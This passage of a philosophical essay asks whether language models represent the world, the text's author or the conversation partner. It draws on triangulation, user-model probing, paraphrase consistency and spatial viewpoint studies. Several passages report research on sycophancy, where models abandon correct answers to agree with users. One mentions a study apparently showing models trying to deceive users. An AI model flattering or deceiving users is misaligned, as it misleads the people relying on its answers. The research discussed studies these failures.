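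The tenant also remains the same person from one message to the next, and what she types depends partly on what the model has just written. If the model outputs "When did you move out?", she can answer, but the landlord's letter stays the same. Bridges and reporters affect a text-only model without being affected by it, so the conversation partner is the only candidate for the distal cause that the model interacts with.

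Pretraining involves no such interaction, because the next token in a training document is the same whatever the model predicts. A base model may learn from transcripts how people talk to each other, but it encounters those people only as authors of its training text. Posttraining adds something closer to a partner, since raters respond to what the model wrote.

### Triangulation

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that interaction helps to determine what a thought is about. James's *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* traces this idea to Davidson's long dispute with his mentor W. V. O. Quine over the distality problem as it applies to speech. They disagreed about which stimuli an interpreter should treat as the cause of what a speaker says about her surroundings. Quine chose the stimulation of her sensory receptors, and Davidson chose the objects themselves.

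Davidson took the name of his solution from surveying. A surveyor who sees a tower from one spot knows its direction but not its distance. If she sights it from two spots a distance b apart, at angles α and β to the line between them, the tower's distance from that line is

d = b / (1/tan α + 1/tan β)

With spots 100 m apart and two angles of 45 degrees, the tower is 50 m away.

In Davidson's version, the two spots are two creatures. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, explains the argument with a cow. The cow causes a person to think "There's a cow", but so do events at the person's eyes and whatever brought cows into existence. Davidson held that nothing in one creature's reactions singles out one of these causes. A second creature then reacts to the same cow and to the first creature's reaction. Events at the first creature's eyes didn't cause the second creature's reaction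 to the cow. The two causal chains meet at the cow, so both creatures are thinking about the cow.

Ludwig objects that the chains meet in many other places too. If two people watching the television news exclaim at the same moment, the common causes of their exclamations include the picture on the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the events in the report. A second observer helps exclude causes that are too near, such as events at one person's eyes, but does little to exclude causes that are too distant. Neander's rule had a similar weakness.

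In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) defends Davidson and separates the problem of a cause's distance from the problem of its "aspect", meaning which of its features matter. On her account, animals without language can solve the distance problem by reacting to each other and to a common cause, which Davidson called primitive triangulation. Solving the aspect problem requires language. Two speakers can disagree about a thing and settle the matter without relying on either one's say-so, and this gives them the idea of being objectively right or wrong. A creature that had always been alone would have only its own judgment to rely on.

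Ludwig thinks a solitary thinker could discover a mistake without anyone's help. For example, someone might take a distant shape on a hillside for a man, then walk closer and find that it is a withered tree.

### When one line runs through the partner

Suppose a user types "There's a cow in my garden" to a text-only model:

cow → user's perception → message → tokens → internal state

The user reacts to the cow and the model reacts to the message. Both reactions go back to the cow, but they also share every later cause up to the user's decision to type. The reasoning that led from the eye out to the cow therefore leads only as far as the user. It is as if the second surveyor had copied down the first one's direction without ever looking at the tower.

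The model is better placed when the conversation is about something that other people have described. If a user who has been to Venice asks about its canals, the same canals are a distal cause of both the user's beliefs and the model's training text, through separate causal chains. The user and the model could disagree about a canal and consult a third text, which is a modest version of what Verheggen asks for. But the model can check what the user says about the cow in the garden only against the user's other messages.

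Even Venice does not meet Davidson's description. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes him as requiring "mutual and simultaneous responses" to common distal stimuli, but people wrote the training text long before the conversation. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) contrasts a language model with a human infant, who learns language by interacting with a community and with the world they share. A language model does not start from such a shared world.

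Burge thinks Davidson asks too much of perceivers. For Davidson, representing objects as parts of an objective world requires a concept of objectivity, which requires language and someone to talk to. Burge objected in his 2010 book that infants and many animals perceive their surroundings without any of this. For Burge, a toad's visual processing and way of life are enough for it to see a worm, even if it has no concept of belief and no other toad to communicate with.

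Burge's objection is strong if Davidson's argument is supposed to cover perception. It is weaker if the argument is about thought and language, as Verheggen presents it, and her primitive triangulation requires no concepts. But a perceiver with size constancy doesn't need even primitive triangulation, so Burge's main point still holds. If he is right, we have to look at a model's internal states to decide whether it represents things, because neither the missing cow nor its conversations with people are evidence either way.

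### Reading and rewriting the user

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports an early sign that models take their partner into account. The experimenters used words that mean different things in American and British English. The chatbots ChatGPT and Vicuna gave the American meaning more often when the partner was American. The effect was larger than in human subjects, but the humans had to infer the partner's background from an accent, while the experimenters told the models what it was.

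Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a "user model" inside LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write conversations in which an invented user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to identify the trait from LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal state at the end of that sentence. The best probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate.

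They then trained further probes at the end of the user's own message and used them to push the model's states towards one value of a trait or a contrasting one while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each trait, GPT-4 compared the pairs of answers to 30 questions and matched them correctly to the trait's values for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. In one case, changing the model's state about the user altered what it asserted about the world, as well as its tone or advice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers pushed that state towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

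The probes' accuracy is less informative than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict. The useful quantity is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg finds that, for the conversations Chen and colleagues used, the wording alone gives scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as the probes' scores. A user who mentions homework and a maths teacher, for example, has already revealed her approximate age. Because the probes could score only slightly higher than the wording alone, their accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out, and the interventions are better evidence.

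Direct statements make a probe's task easier still. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on user introductions, some of which stated the user's demographic group, and the probes reached 100 per cent accuracy within the first half of the layers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes in a similar way on stated cues, then applied them to natural conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. The fall may come partly from a change of standard, because in the natural conversations the "correct" trait was whatever the model inferred. But if "I am a woman" and a conversation that only suggests it led to the same internal state, the probes should have carried over better.

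In Holmov and colleagues' own method, one copy of a model reads a natural conversation. A second copy receives only a multiple-choice question about the user and 128 numbers computed from the first copy's internal state. Training adjusts the link between the copies until the second answers as the model would after reading the conversation. The researchers could then shift the 128 numbers towards another trait and see whether the answers about the user changed.

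| Change made inside Llama-3.1-8B | Answers about the user that changed |
|---|---|
| Along the learned direction for the trait | 78% |
| Along a direction taken from the raw internal state | 21% |
| Along a random direction | 13% |

All three changes were the same size, so their effects differed because of their direction. The edit also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other traits, so it was not very precise. In Qwen3-8B the advantage was smaller, and random changes alone altered 27 per cent of the answers.

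These controls are strong evidence that the models' answers depend on states that carry information about the user. But Holmov and colleagues compare the model with itself, so their results don't show that it represented any user correctly. The experiments also don't show whether these states are about the conversation partner or the author of the text in the user's turn. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, the invented user writes every user message, so the results fit either reading. A better test would be a conversation in which a 25-year-old tenant pastes in a letter from a 70-year-old landlord. A state that represents age should change when the letter begins only if it represents the writer's age rather than the partner's.

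### Telling the user's belief from the fact

A second test has to separate the partner from the world. Suppose the context contains a reliable council notice about a bridge, and the user also gives an opinion. An experimenter can keep the notice fixed and vary the opinion, then keep the opinion fixed and vary the notice. Two questions reveal which of them the model's answers follow:

| Notice | User's opinion | "Is the bridge closed?" | "Do I believe it is closed?" |
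|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Closed | Open | Yes | No |
| Open | Closed | No | Yes |
| Open | Open | No | No |

Models sometimes base an answer about the bridge on facts about the user, and they also make the opposite mistake of basing an answer about the user on facts about the bridge.

A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they are likely to want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked models the same questions with and without a user's opinion. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so posttraining can reward agreeing with the partner even when the partner is wrong.

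A model can reasonably move some way towards the user's view, because an opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7, and a user who is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions chooses the other. The odds on the model's answer fall from 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.2/0.8 ≈ 0.58, which is a probability of 0.37, so the model should change its answer. If it had started at 0.99, the probability would still be 0.96, and it should keep its answer.

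In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, switching to a correct answer in 43.5 per cent of all cases and to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent. Counting every change as flattery would therefore exaggerate the problem, but a model whose answers depended only on the facts would not have switched to incorrect ones.

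*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) reports the opposite mistake in tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether he holds it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

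The models did much better with false beliefs that belonged to someone else:

| | False belief of a third person | False belief of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Older models in the study | 79% | 52.5% |
| Newer models in the study | 95% | 62.6% |

The newer models could evidently separate a belief from a fact, since they did so when the belief was a third person's. Something about the user's position in the conversation interfered. One possible explanation is that posttraining teaches models to correct users' errors, so they answer "Is this true?" when the user asks "Do I believe this?" If so, the low scores are weak evidence that the models lacked information about what the user believed. These models are old by 2026 standards, and the size of the gap may have changed.

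### Tiehen's argument

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that no standard language model could represent a partner's beliefs. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states and use them to explain and predict behaviour. Tiehen treats it as a causal theory, with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that a system can't learn causes from correlations alone.

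His example is prayer in Murcia, in Spain. Church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely reason is that drought led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. So

P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

does not imply that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do" means that someone intervenes to bring the prayer about. Since Tiehen holds that language models learn only correlations, he concludes that they understand neither causes nor minds. They therefore can't intend to change a listener's beliefs, which on his view an assertion requires.

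GPT-4 and other models nevertheless do well on stories about characters with false beliefs. Tiehen argues that we can't observe mental states but the words for them are on the page, so a model can learn how "believes" and "wants" go with other words without inferring any mental state. He adds that a system with a real theory of mind would use it all the time, by lying, pleading or bargaining to get what it wanted, and he finds little evidence of this.

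However, networks trained on sequences can track more than the words or symbols they receive. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that received only lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the network's internal activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, although no input had shown the board. Tiehen could reply that the moves and the rules determine the state of the board, and that tracking it doesn't require understanding causes.

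The best reply concerns the claim that models learn only from correlations. Tiehen takes Pearl's view for granted and acknowledges that some researchers reject it. But even if Pearl is right, conversation doesn't have the structure of prayer in Murcia. A model's output depends only on its context and a random draw. Once the context is fixed, the partner's hidden thoughts can't influence both the output and the reply in the way that drought influenced both prayer and rain. Therefore

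P(reply | context, do(output)) = P(reply | context, output)

When raters judge a model's answers during posttraining, their judgements are in effect the results of many small experiments on people. Tiehen himself says that models have all the causal access to minds they need, because they can affect us with words.

This reply shows that a model has evidence about causes available to it, but doesn't show that the model learns a theory of mind from that evidence. Training might teach it only which answers win approval. The same doubt applies to sycophancy, which looks like the constant attention to other minds that Tiehen says is missing. A model could produce much of it by agreeing with whatever appears in the user's turn, without representing anyone's belief. Deception would be harder to explain this way. Tiehen accepts that regular lying in pursuit of a goal would be much stronger evidence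 of a theory of mind than any test score, and he mentions a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues that, taken at face value, shows models trying to deceive users.

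## Stability when the wording changes

The remaining question is whether a model holds anything constant when the tokens change. The simplest way to change the tokens is to reword the text, which psychologists tried with people decades before anyone tried it with language models.

In 1972 the psychologists Bransford, Barclay and Franks had people listen to sentences and later tested which ones they recognised. Some test sentences differed from the originals by a single word.

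| Sentence heard | Sentence in the test | Did people think they had heard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them. | The same, but ending "beneath it" | Often |
| Three turtles rested beside a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them. | The same, but ending "beneath it" | Rarely |

In both rows "them" becomes "it", so the size of the change in wording can't explain the different results. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, attribute the difference to the scene described. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath the turtles is also beneath the log. If they are beside it, the new sentence puts the fish in a different place. Zwaan and Radvansky propose that people remember a situation model, a mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes. People may also store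 a representation of the text.

In the first row, the fish is under the turtles in one sentence and under the log in the other. The two sentences describe the same scene only because of where the turtles are. People were therefore confusing sentences with different meanings, not paraphrases.

The effect is well known but has not replicated consistently. Jahn (2004), in *Three turtles in danger*, reproduced it only when the text implied that the spatial relations mattered causally, for example because the fish were likely to attack the turtles. In later experiments, a judgement task made people consider whether the relations mattered, and Jahn concluded that people reliably represent spatial information when it is relevant. FORRT's *Sentence memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2025 Bulgarian attempt by Rachev that found no significant effect of this kind, and classes the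 outcome as uninformative. Readers can evidently keep track of a scene across changes of wording, but they may not do so when the spatial relations seem irrelevant.

The stimulation can also vary far more than in the turtle sentences. Zwaan and Radvansky cite a 1979 study by Baggett in which students who saw a short film and students who heard a matching story recalled the events in a similar structure. They also describe an experiment on translating French, which has no word for "it". One text mentions France's Catholic tradition and continues with "elle", literally "she". Fluent translators wrote "it" 90 per cent of the time in such passages, while weaker students chose "he" or "she" 63 per cent of the time. The fluent translators must have kept track of what the pronoun stood for.

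A recognition test would reveal little about a language model, because the original sentence is usually still in its context. The model could detect that "them" had become "it" and still represent the same scene for both wordings. Most researchers have instead reworded a question and checked whether the model's answer changes.

### The same question in other words

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. A model would be inconsistent if it completed "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." with NBC but "Seinfeld premiered on ..." with ABC. The researchers wrote or collected 328 such patterns for 38 relations, and measured consistency on the 31 that allow only one answer.

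The consistency score is the percentage of pairs of patterns for a relation on which the model gives the same answer. With n patterns there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight patterns make 28. If a model gives one answer to seven of them and another to the eighth, seven of the 28 pairs disagree and the score is 75 per cent. The most consistent model, BERT-large, scored 61.1 per cent on average. It gave the right answer to the standard pattern 48.1 per cent of the time, but to every pattern for a fact only 29.5 per cent of the time.

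A much simpler program was more consistent. It always gave the most common answer for the relation, whatever the subject of the question, so it was 100 per cent consistent and 23.1 per cent accurate. Elazar and colleagues deliberately define consistency without reference to truth, so the score is legitimate, but it shows why stability alone is poor evidence of constancy. Someone who saw every person as 1.8 m tall would have stable impressions of height but would lack size constancy.

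These models are now very old, but later ones also change their answers when the wording varies. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models on average gave two or more different answers to between 15 and 30 per cent of questions, although these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care with their paraphrases. A language model rewrote each question, and the researchers discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original. A language model then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and another program checked that each implied the other. Human annotators agreed that the remaining pairs matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The researchers also removed randomness from the models' choice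 of tokens, so any difference between answers had to come from the wording.

The researchers tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematical problems. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but this hid many changes in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was right 52.3 per cent of the time with the original wording, and 52.7 per cent when the researchers took its most frequent result across all wordings of each question. Yet the two results differed on 16.5 per cent of the questions.

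In the worst cases across all the models, this kind of mismatch affected about 23 per cent of questions, and up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. The study's newest OpenAI models were from the GPT-4.1 family, so these rates may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

The figures are harder to interpret partly because Faghih and colleagues graded answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A mismatch can therefore be between an answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch on 21.8 per cent of questions, but it was right on only 9.1 per cent with the original wording and 6.8 per cent by the most frequent result. Even if those were entirely different questions, they would account for only 15.9 points, so on at least 5.9 per cent of questions the model must have switched between a wrong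 answer and no answer. The method also misses some changes, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect".

Small flaws in the paraphrases also add up. If each of five paraphrases has a 5 per cent chance of asking something slightly different, then the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A flawed paraphrase won't always change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged. Still, the mismatch rate is better evidence of instability than the 47 per cent figure, because one bad paraphrase will rarely change the most frequent result.

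Models often got a question right in at least one wording. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about models that answer a question correctly and then fail on its paraphrase, but concedes that establishing whether a model knows a fact is difficult. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right on at least one of five wordings with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. Lucky guesses are much less likely when the model has to produce a name or a date without options, as in SimpleQA, so unreliable retrieval is a more plausible explanation there.

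If this is correct, the instability resembles a failure to recognise the question. The model has learned the fact from text but can recall it with one wording and not another. A person with this problem could say when Seinfeld began if asked about its "premiere" but not if asked about its "first broadcast".

### What a paraphrase keeps the same

If a model passed these tests, it might be keeping track of the content a sentence expresses in its context, whether or not that content is true. "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is shut" mean the same thing even if the bridge is open, so treating them alike doesn't show that the model is keeping track of the bridge. When the paraphrases are questions, they have in common what someone is asking.

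The same applies across languages. "Le pont est fermé" shares almost no tokens with "The bridge is closed", so a common internal state for both would be impressive. To test whether the model uses such a state, an experimenter could find a change to the model's internal state that makes it answer "open" after the English sentence, then make the same change after the French one. If the answer changes there too, the model is relying on something that the two sentences have in common. That could be just their meaning, which they share even if the bridge is open, so the result would not show that the model represents the bridge itself.

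A model's state might therefore be about what is said, just as it might be about the world, the author or the conversation partner. Philosophers disagree about whether even people perceive what is said.

Brogaard (2020), in *Seeing and Hearing Meanings*, argues that a listener may experience the same meaning through different sounds, as when someone hears "Homo sapiens evolved 200,000 years ago" and then "Human beings evolved 200,000 years ago." Brogaard compares this with seeing a square in a solid black patch, in an arrangement of dots and in a few line segments. A sentence doesn't need a particular sound to have a certain meaning for the listener, just as a figure doesn't need a particular arrangement to look square.

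Much of Brogaard's evidence concerns how automatically people understand language. People are slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, apparently because they can't help reading it. A word can lose its meaning when someone repeats it many times, much as a constant smell fades. The word "telephone" stands out among scrambled versions of itself, although Brogaard concedes that any familiar string of letters might do the same.

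This argument would be hard to extend to a language model. Brogaard argues that understanding speech is not normally an inference, but defines an inference as a step between states of a conscious person that the person could become aware of. By that definition, an unconscious machine never makes inferences, so the absence of inference in a model would not be evidence about whether it perceives meanings.

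In *Speech Sounds and the Direct Meeting of Minds*, Smith accepts that we hear people as saying things but denies that we find the meanings in the sounds. We hear an unfamiliar language as a stream of sound without clear breaks between words, while a native speaker hears sentences. Smith concludes that listeners directly perceive the source of the sounds, a human voice, and attach meanings to the words they hear.

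Smith argues against the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that anyone who knows a language can perceive meaning directly in speech. McDowell appeals to the experience of understanding, in which we don't hear noises first and then work out what they mean. Smith replies that Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, started from the same experience and concluded that fast, unconscious processes analyse the sounds before we are aware of anything, so we can't use the experience to tell which of them is right. This reply also weakens Brogaard's appeal to automatic understanding, since Fodor's processes would be just as automatic.

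Smith thinks that the only thing we directly perceive in speech is the voice, which is missing from a text-only model's tokens. On this view, the model could still attach meanings to tokens, as a reader does to print, but it wouldn't perceive those meanings.

Pettit (2010), in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension*, argues that the dispute is about justification. Both sides agree that a listener's command of a language helps to produce understanding, but they disagree about whether the listener also needs good grounds for trusting it, as we need good grounds for the premises of an argument. When a desk looks brown to someone, nobody asks whether they are justified in having it look that way. Pettit thinks understanding speech is like seeing the desk, because psychological evidence suggests that our command of grammar and meaning belongs to a specialised system and not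 to the person as a whole. This framing is hard to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear what in the model would count as the person.

Another difficulty is that the words on a page are caused by the writer's intention to convey a meaning, not by the meaning itself. Brogaard's own examples also point to the writer. If someone asks "Do you have anything to drink here?" and the listener hears "Do you have any beer?", Brogaard would call this a misperception, because the speaker conveyed something else. So if a model's state could be mistaken in this way, it might be about what the author meant. Applying Schulte's immediacy condition to a single report gave the same result.

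Sarcasm could help show whether a model tracks what a speaker means or only the literal content. In one of Brogaard's examples, a lecturer complains that a student's mother keeps phoning about his grade, and a colleague replies, "Yeah, UM students are so independent," meaning that they are not. A model that tracks what the colleague means should treat the remark like a sincere statement that these students are not very independent, while a model that tracks only the literal content should treat the remark and that statement as opposites. Ordinary paraphrases can't reveal this difference because they normally preserve both the literal content and the intention.

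### Different evidence for one fact

To test whether a model tracks a fact, we need texts that differ in meaning but give evidence about the same fact. For example, "The water covers the third step" and "The boats float level with the quay" both indicate how high the water is in a harbour.

Knowing English isn't enough to connect them. Suppose the third step is 3.0 m above the harbour floor, and the boats' decks are 0.8 m above the water. If a boat's deck is level with the quay, then

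height of water = height of quay − 0.8 m

A ledge on the harbour wall is 2.9 m above the floor. Whether the two reports agree about the ledge depends on the quay:

| Report | Quay 4.0 m high | Quay 3.5 m high |
|---|---|---|
| "The water covers the third step" | Water above 3.0 m; ledge under water | Water above 3.0 m; ledge under water |
| "The boats float level with the quay" | Water at 3.2 m; ledge under water | Water at 2.7 m; ledge dry |

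The experimenter would tell the model the measurements, give it one of the reports and ask about the ledge. The model's answer should be the same for both reports in the harbour with the higher quay, but the same two reports should lead to different answers in the other harbour. The turtle experiment used the same logic, with one change of wording that mattered in one scene and not in the other.

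Inferring the height of the water from the report about the boats is also closer to size constancy than paraphrase is. A visual angle of 10 degrees indicates a person's height only when combined with the distance, and the report indicates the height of the water only when combined with the height of the quay. Burge looks for this kind of processing, in which the relevant variation depends on the attribute. A model could also be wrong about the water without being wrong about what someone said, for example if it understood the report perfectly but used the measurements of another harbour.

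Paraphrase benchmarks can't supply this evidence because their quality checks remove the pairs that would provide it. Faghih and colleagues kept a pair of questions only if each implied the other. The two harbour reports would fail that check, since neither implies the other without the measurements.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tested something closer to the harbour case, using routes through a network instead of sentences. They numbered the junctions and trained small models on sequences that gave a start, a goal and then a series of steps, each a number to add to the current junction. A route that starts at 10 with steps of 3 and 4 leads to junction 17, and so does one that starts at 12 with a step of 5. The number 17 appears in neither sequence, so the model has to work out the position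 from different evidence in each case.

The researchers then compared the models' internal states for different routes. On their scale, 1 means that two states point in exactly the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the results for randomly generated networks:

| What the model learned to predict | Same goal and next position | Same goal, different next position | Different goal, same next position | Baseline |
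|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next token | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The next four tokens | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

With ordinary next-token training, different routes led to more similar states when they shared both the goal and the next position. The similarity was still only 0.29, far from a single shared state. Training on four tokens at a time raised it to 0.44 but also made states more similar when the positions differed, and the gap between the first two columns shrank from 0.18 to 0.14.

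More convergence is not always better, because a model can make its states alike by losing a distinction it needs. In a small example from the same study, one path runs from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. When Zhong and colleagues trained a simple model to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a connection from A to D, which neither path contained. C and D both lead to E, so training led the model to represent them as partly interchangeable.

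Accurate prediction also does not guarantee that different evidence leads a model to the same position. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues of models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models predicted the next step almost perfectly but often failed to capture the street network as a whole, and small disturbances led them to produce impossible routes.

Even the convergence in the random networks has a second explanation. Two routes with the same goal and the same next position normally continue in the same way, so a shared state could represent the tokens to produce next rather than a place. The harbour example can distinguish these explanations because the height of the water determines the answers to two otherwise unrelated questions, whether the ledge is dry and whether a tall boat can pass under a bridge. Suppose an experimenter altered a model's internal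 state after the report about the steps, and its answers to both questions changed as they would if the water were lower. If the same alteration changed both answers in the same way after the report about the boats, the state would be hard to explain as a record of either report or as preparation for one particular answer.

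## Stability when the point of view changes

A text can also vary because someone describes the same scene from a different place. This resembles vision more than rewording does, since the image on the retina changes whenever the viewer moves.

### The tilted coin

When a round coin tilts away from a viewer, its outline on the retina becomes an ellipse. For a coin that is not too close, the proportions are

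width / height = cos(tilt)

so a tilt of 60 degrees gives an ellipse half as wide as it is high. An elliptical coin of those proportions, facing the viewer, produces the same outline. To see the round coin as round, the visual system has to combine the outline with an estimate of the tilt, just as it needs the distance to arrive at a person's height.

Hardly anyone disputes that the tilted coin looks round, but people disagree about whether it also looks elliptical. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that it doesn't look elliptical in any sense. Burge and Burge think that people are often aware of an elliptical shape but sense it without perceiving it. Painters learn to draw this shape accurately, while most people who try to report it give a shape between the ellipse and the circle.

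Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, reply that they claim only that a tilted circular coin and an elliptical coin share an aspect of their appearance, not that people perceive some extra thing between the coin and the eye. A red square is harder to find among red triangles than among blue ones because of the shared colour, and they think an elliptical coin is harder to find beside a tilted circular one for the same kind of reason. On this view, subjects should be less accurate as well as slower, so the drop in accuracy supports their claim. Burge and Burge's complaint about shading and visible edges is harder to answer, because an experiment that removed every cue except the outline would leave subjects unable to tell the two coins apart.

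The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, because Burge and Burge accept that the two coins look alike in one respect. They attribute the likeness to *how* vision represents the circle, and deny that an ellipse is part of *what* it represents. Both sides can agree that vision keeps track of the tilt as well as the shape, since a person needs both to pick the coin up. By analogy, a language model given descriptions of the same layout from two viewpoints should give the same answers about the layout, and still be able to work out what is on each observer's left. Its internal states for the two descriptions don't need to be identical.

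### Words that depend on a viewpoint

Words like "I", "here" and "yesterday", which philosophers call indexicals, refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. If Ann writes in the kitchen on Tuesday, "I left the keys here yesterday," and Ben writes on Wednesday, "Ann left the keys in the kitchen two days ago," they report the same event. But if Ben writes Ann's exact words in the hall on Wednesday, his sentence is about himself, the hall and Tuesday.

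Paraphrase tests change a sentence's tokens but keep its content. Indexicals, such as "I" and "today", also allow the opposite test, in which the tokens stay the same and the content changes. Vision allows both kinds of test too. An example of the second is that a nearby child and a more distant adult can fill the same visual angle. To pass both tests, a model must combine the sentence with information about the speaker, such as a name and date at the top of a message.

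"Left" is more complicated because the viewpoint may not be the speaker's. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives the example of a bag that is to the left of a man from the camera's viewpoint but to the right from his own.

Verbs such as "buy" and "sell" also present one event from two sides. "Ann sold Ben the car" and "Ben bought the car from Ann" describe the same sale. A model could handle this pair by learning a rule of English, changing the verb and swapping the names, so success here adds little evidence beyond success with ordinary paraphrases. No such rule converts "left" into "west", because the answer depends on which way someone is facing.

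### One town in two descriptions

*Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions* (Taylor and Tversky, 1992) uses a route description and a survey description of each of four invented places. A route description takes the reader through the place, using words such as "left" and "right". A survey description presents the place from above, using compass directions.

One of the places is a small town called Etna. In the survey description, the School is across the street from the west side of the park, the Store from the north side and the Town Hall from the east side. The Gas Station is at the northwest corner of River Highway and Mountain Road.

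In the route description, a driver arrives heading east on River Highway. A reader can work out the compass positions by measuring headings in degrees clockwise from north, so east is 90. A left turn subtracts 90 from the heading, and a right turn adds 90. Anything on the driver's left lies in the direction of the heading minus 90.

| Driver's turn | New heading | Landmark | Side of the street |
|---|---|---|---|
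| Left onto Mountain Road | 0 (north) | Gas Station, on the left | West |
| Left onto Maple Street | 270 (west) | Park, on the right | North |
| Right at the end of Maple Street | 0 (north) | School, on the left | West |
| Right at the next corner | 90 (east) | Store, on the left | North |
| Right onto Mountain Road | 180 (south) | Town Hall, on the left | East |

The driver went round the park, so "on your left" meant west for the School, north for the Store and east for the Town Hall. The layout matches the survey description.

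Someone who has worked out this layout can answer new questions from either viewpoint. For example, a driver going from the Town Hall to the Gas Station passes Maple Street on the right. If an experimenter changed one word of the route description so that the driver arrived heading west, the School would be east of the park and every other compass position would also be reversed, but Maple Street would still be on the driver's right. There is no obvious reason why a model that had only learned which words go together would change all the compass answers and none of the left–right answers.

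Taylor and Tversky's subjects studied the descriptions at their own pace, judged statements about the places true or false, and drew maps from memory. Some statements came straight from a description, while others required an inference. Subjects judged the inferences as quickly and accurately from the other viewpoint as from the one they had read. This held in all four experiments, including one in which subjects read a single description and didn't know they would have to draw a map. The maps were also good, and in the first experiment readers of route descriptions averaged 1.31 errors out of a possible 12.5, while readers of survey descriptions averaged 0.68.

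Taylor and Tversky conclude that both groups formed the same kind of mental model of the place. They compare it to an architect's three-dimensional model, which people can look at from any side but not from every side at once. The equal speeds support this conclusion, because a reader who had stored only a route should need extra time to convert it into a map. But showing that there is no difference is harder than finding one. A 1985 study by Perrig and Kintsch, which Taylor and Tversky used as their starting point, found some effect of viewpoint among women. Its subjects made so many errors, though, that they may not have formed complete models.

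Subjects also remembered something of the text itself, since they did better on statements taken from the description they had read than on statements from the other one. As with the coin, the layout could stay stable for them while they retained some information about how they had encountered it.

### Language models on similar tasks

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of 100 simulated homes, written in eight languages. The easiest questions asked for simple facts about single objects, and harder ones required a change of viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89 per cent on the easiest questions but only about a quarter on the viewpoint questions (the paper gives both 23 and 26 per cent). Whenever a model scored above 40 per cent on the simple facts in a language, its viewpoint score in that language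 was less than half as high.

The wording of the descriptions doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. GPT-4o's viewpoint score was 32 per cent when Pan and colleagues used ordinary English sentences and 34 per cent when they used structured text. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 percentage points, so the model could work out many of the answers from the information it had. The same instruction lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, by 16 points.

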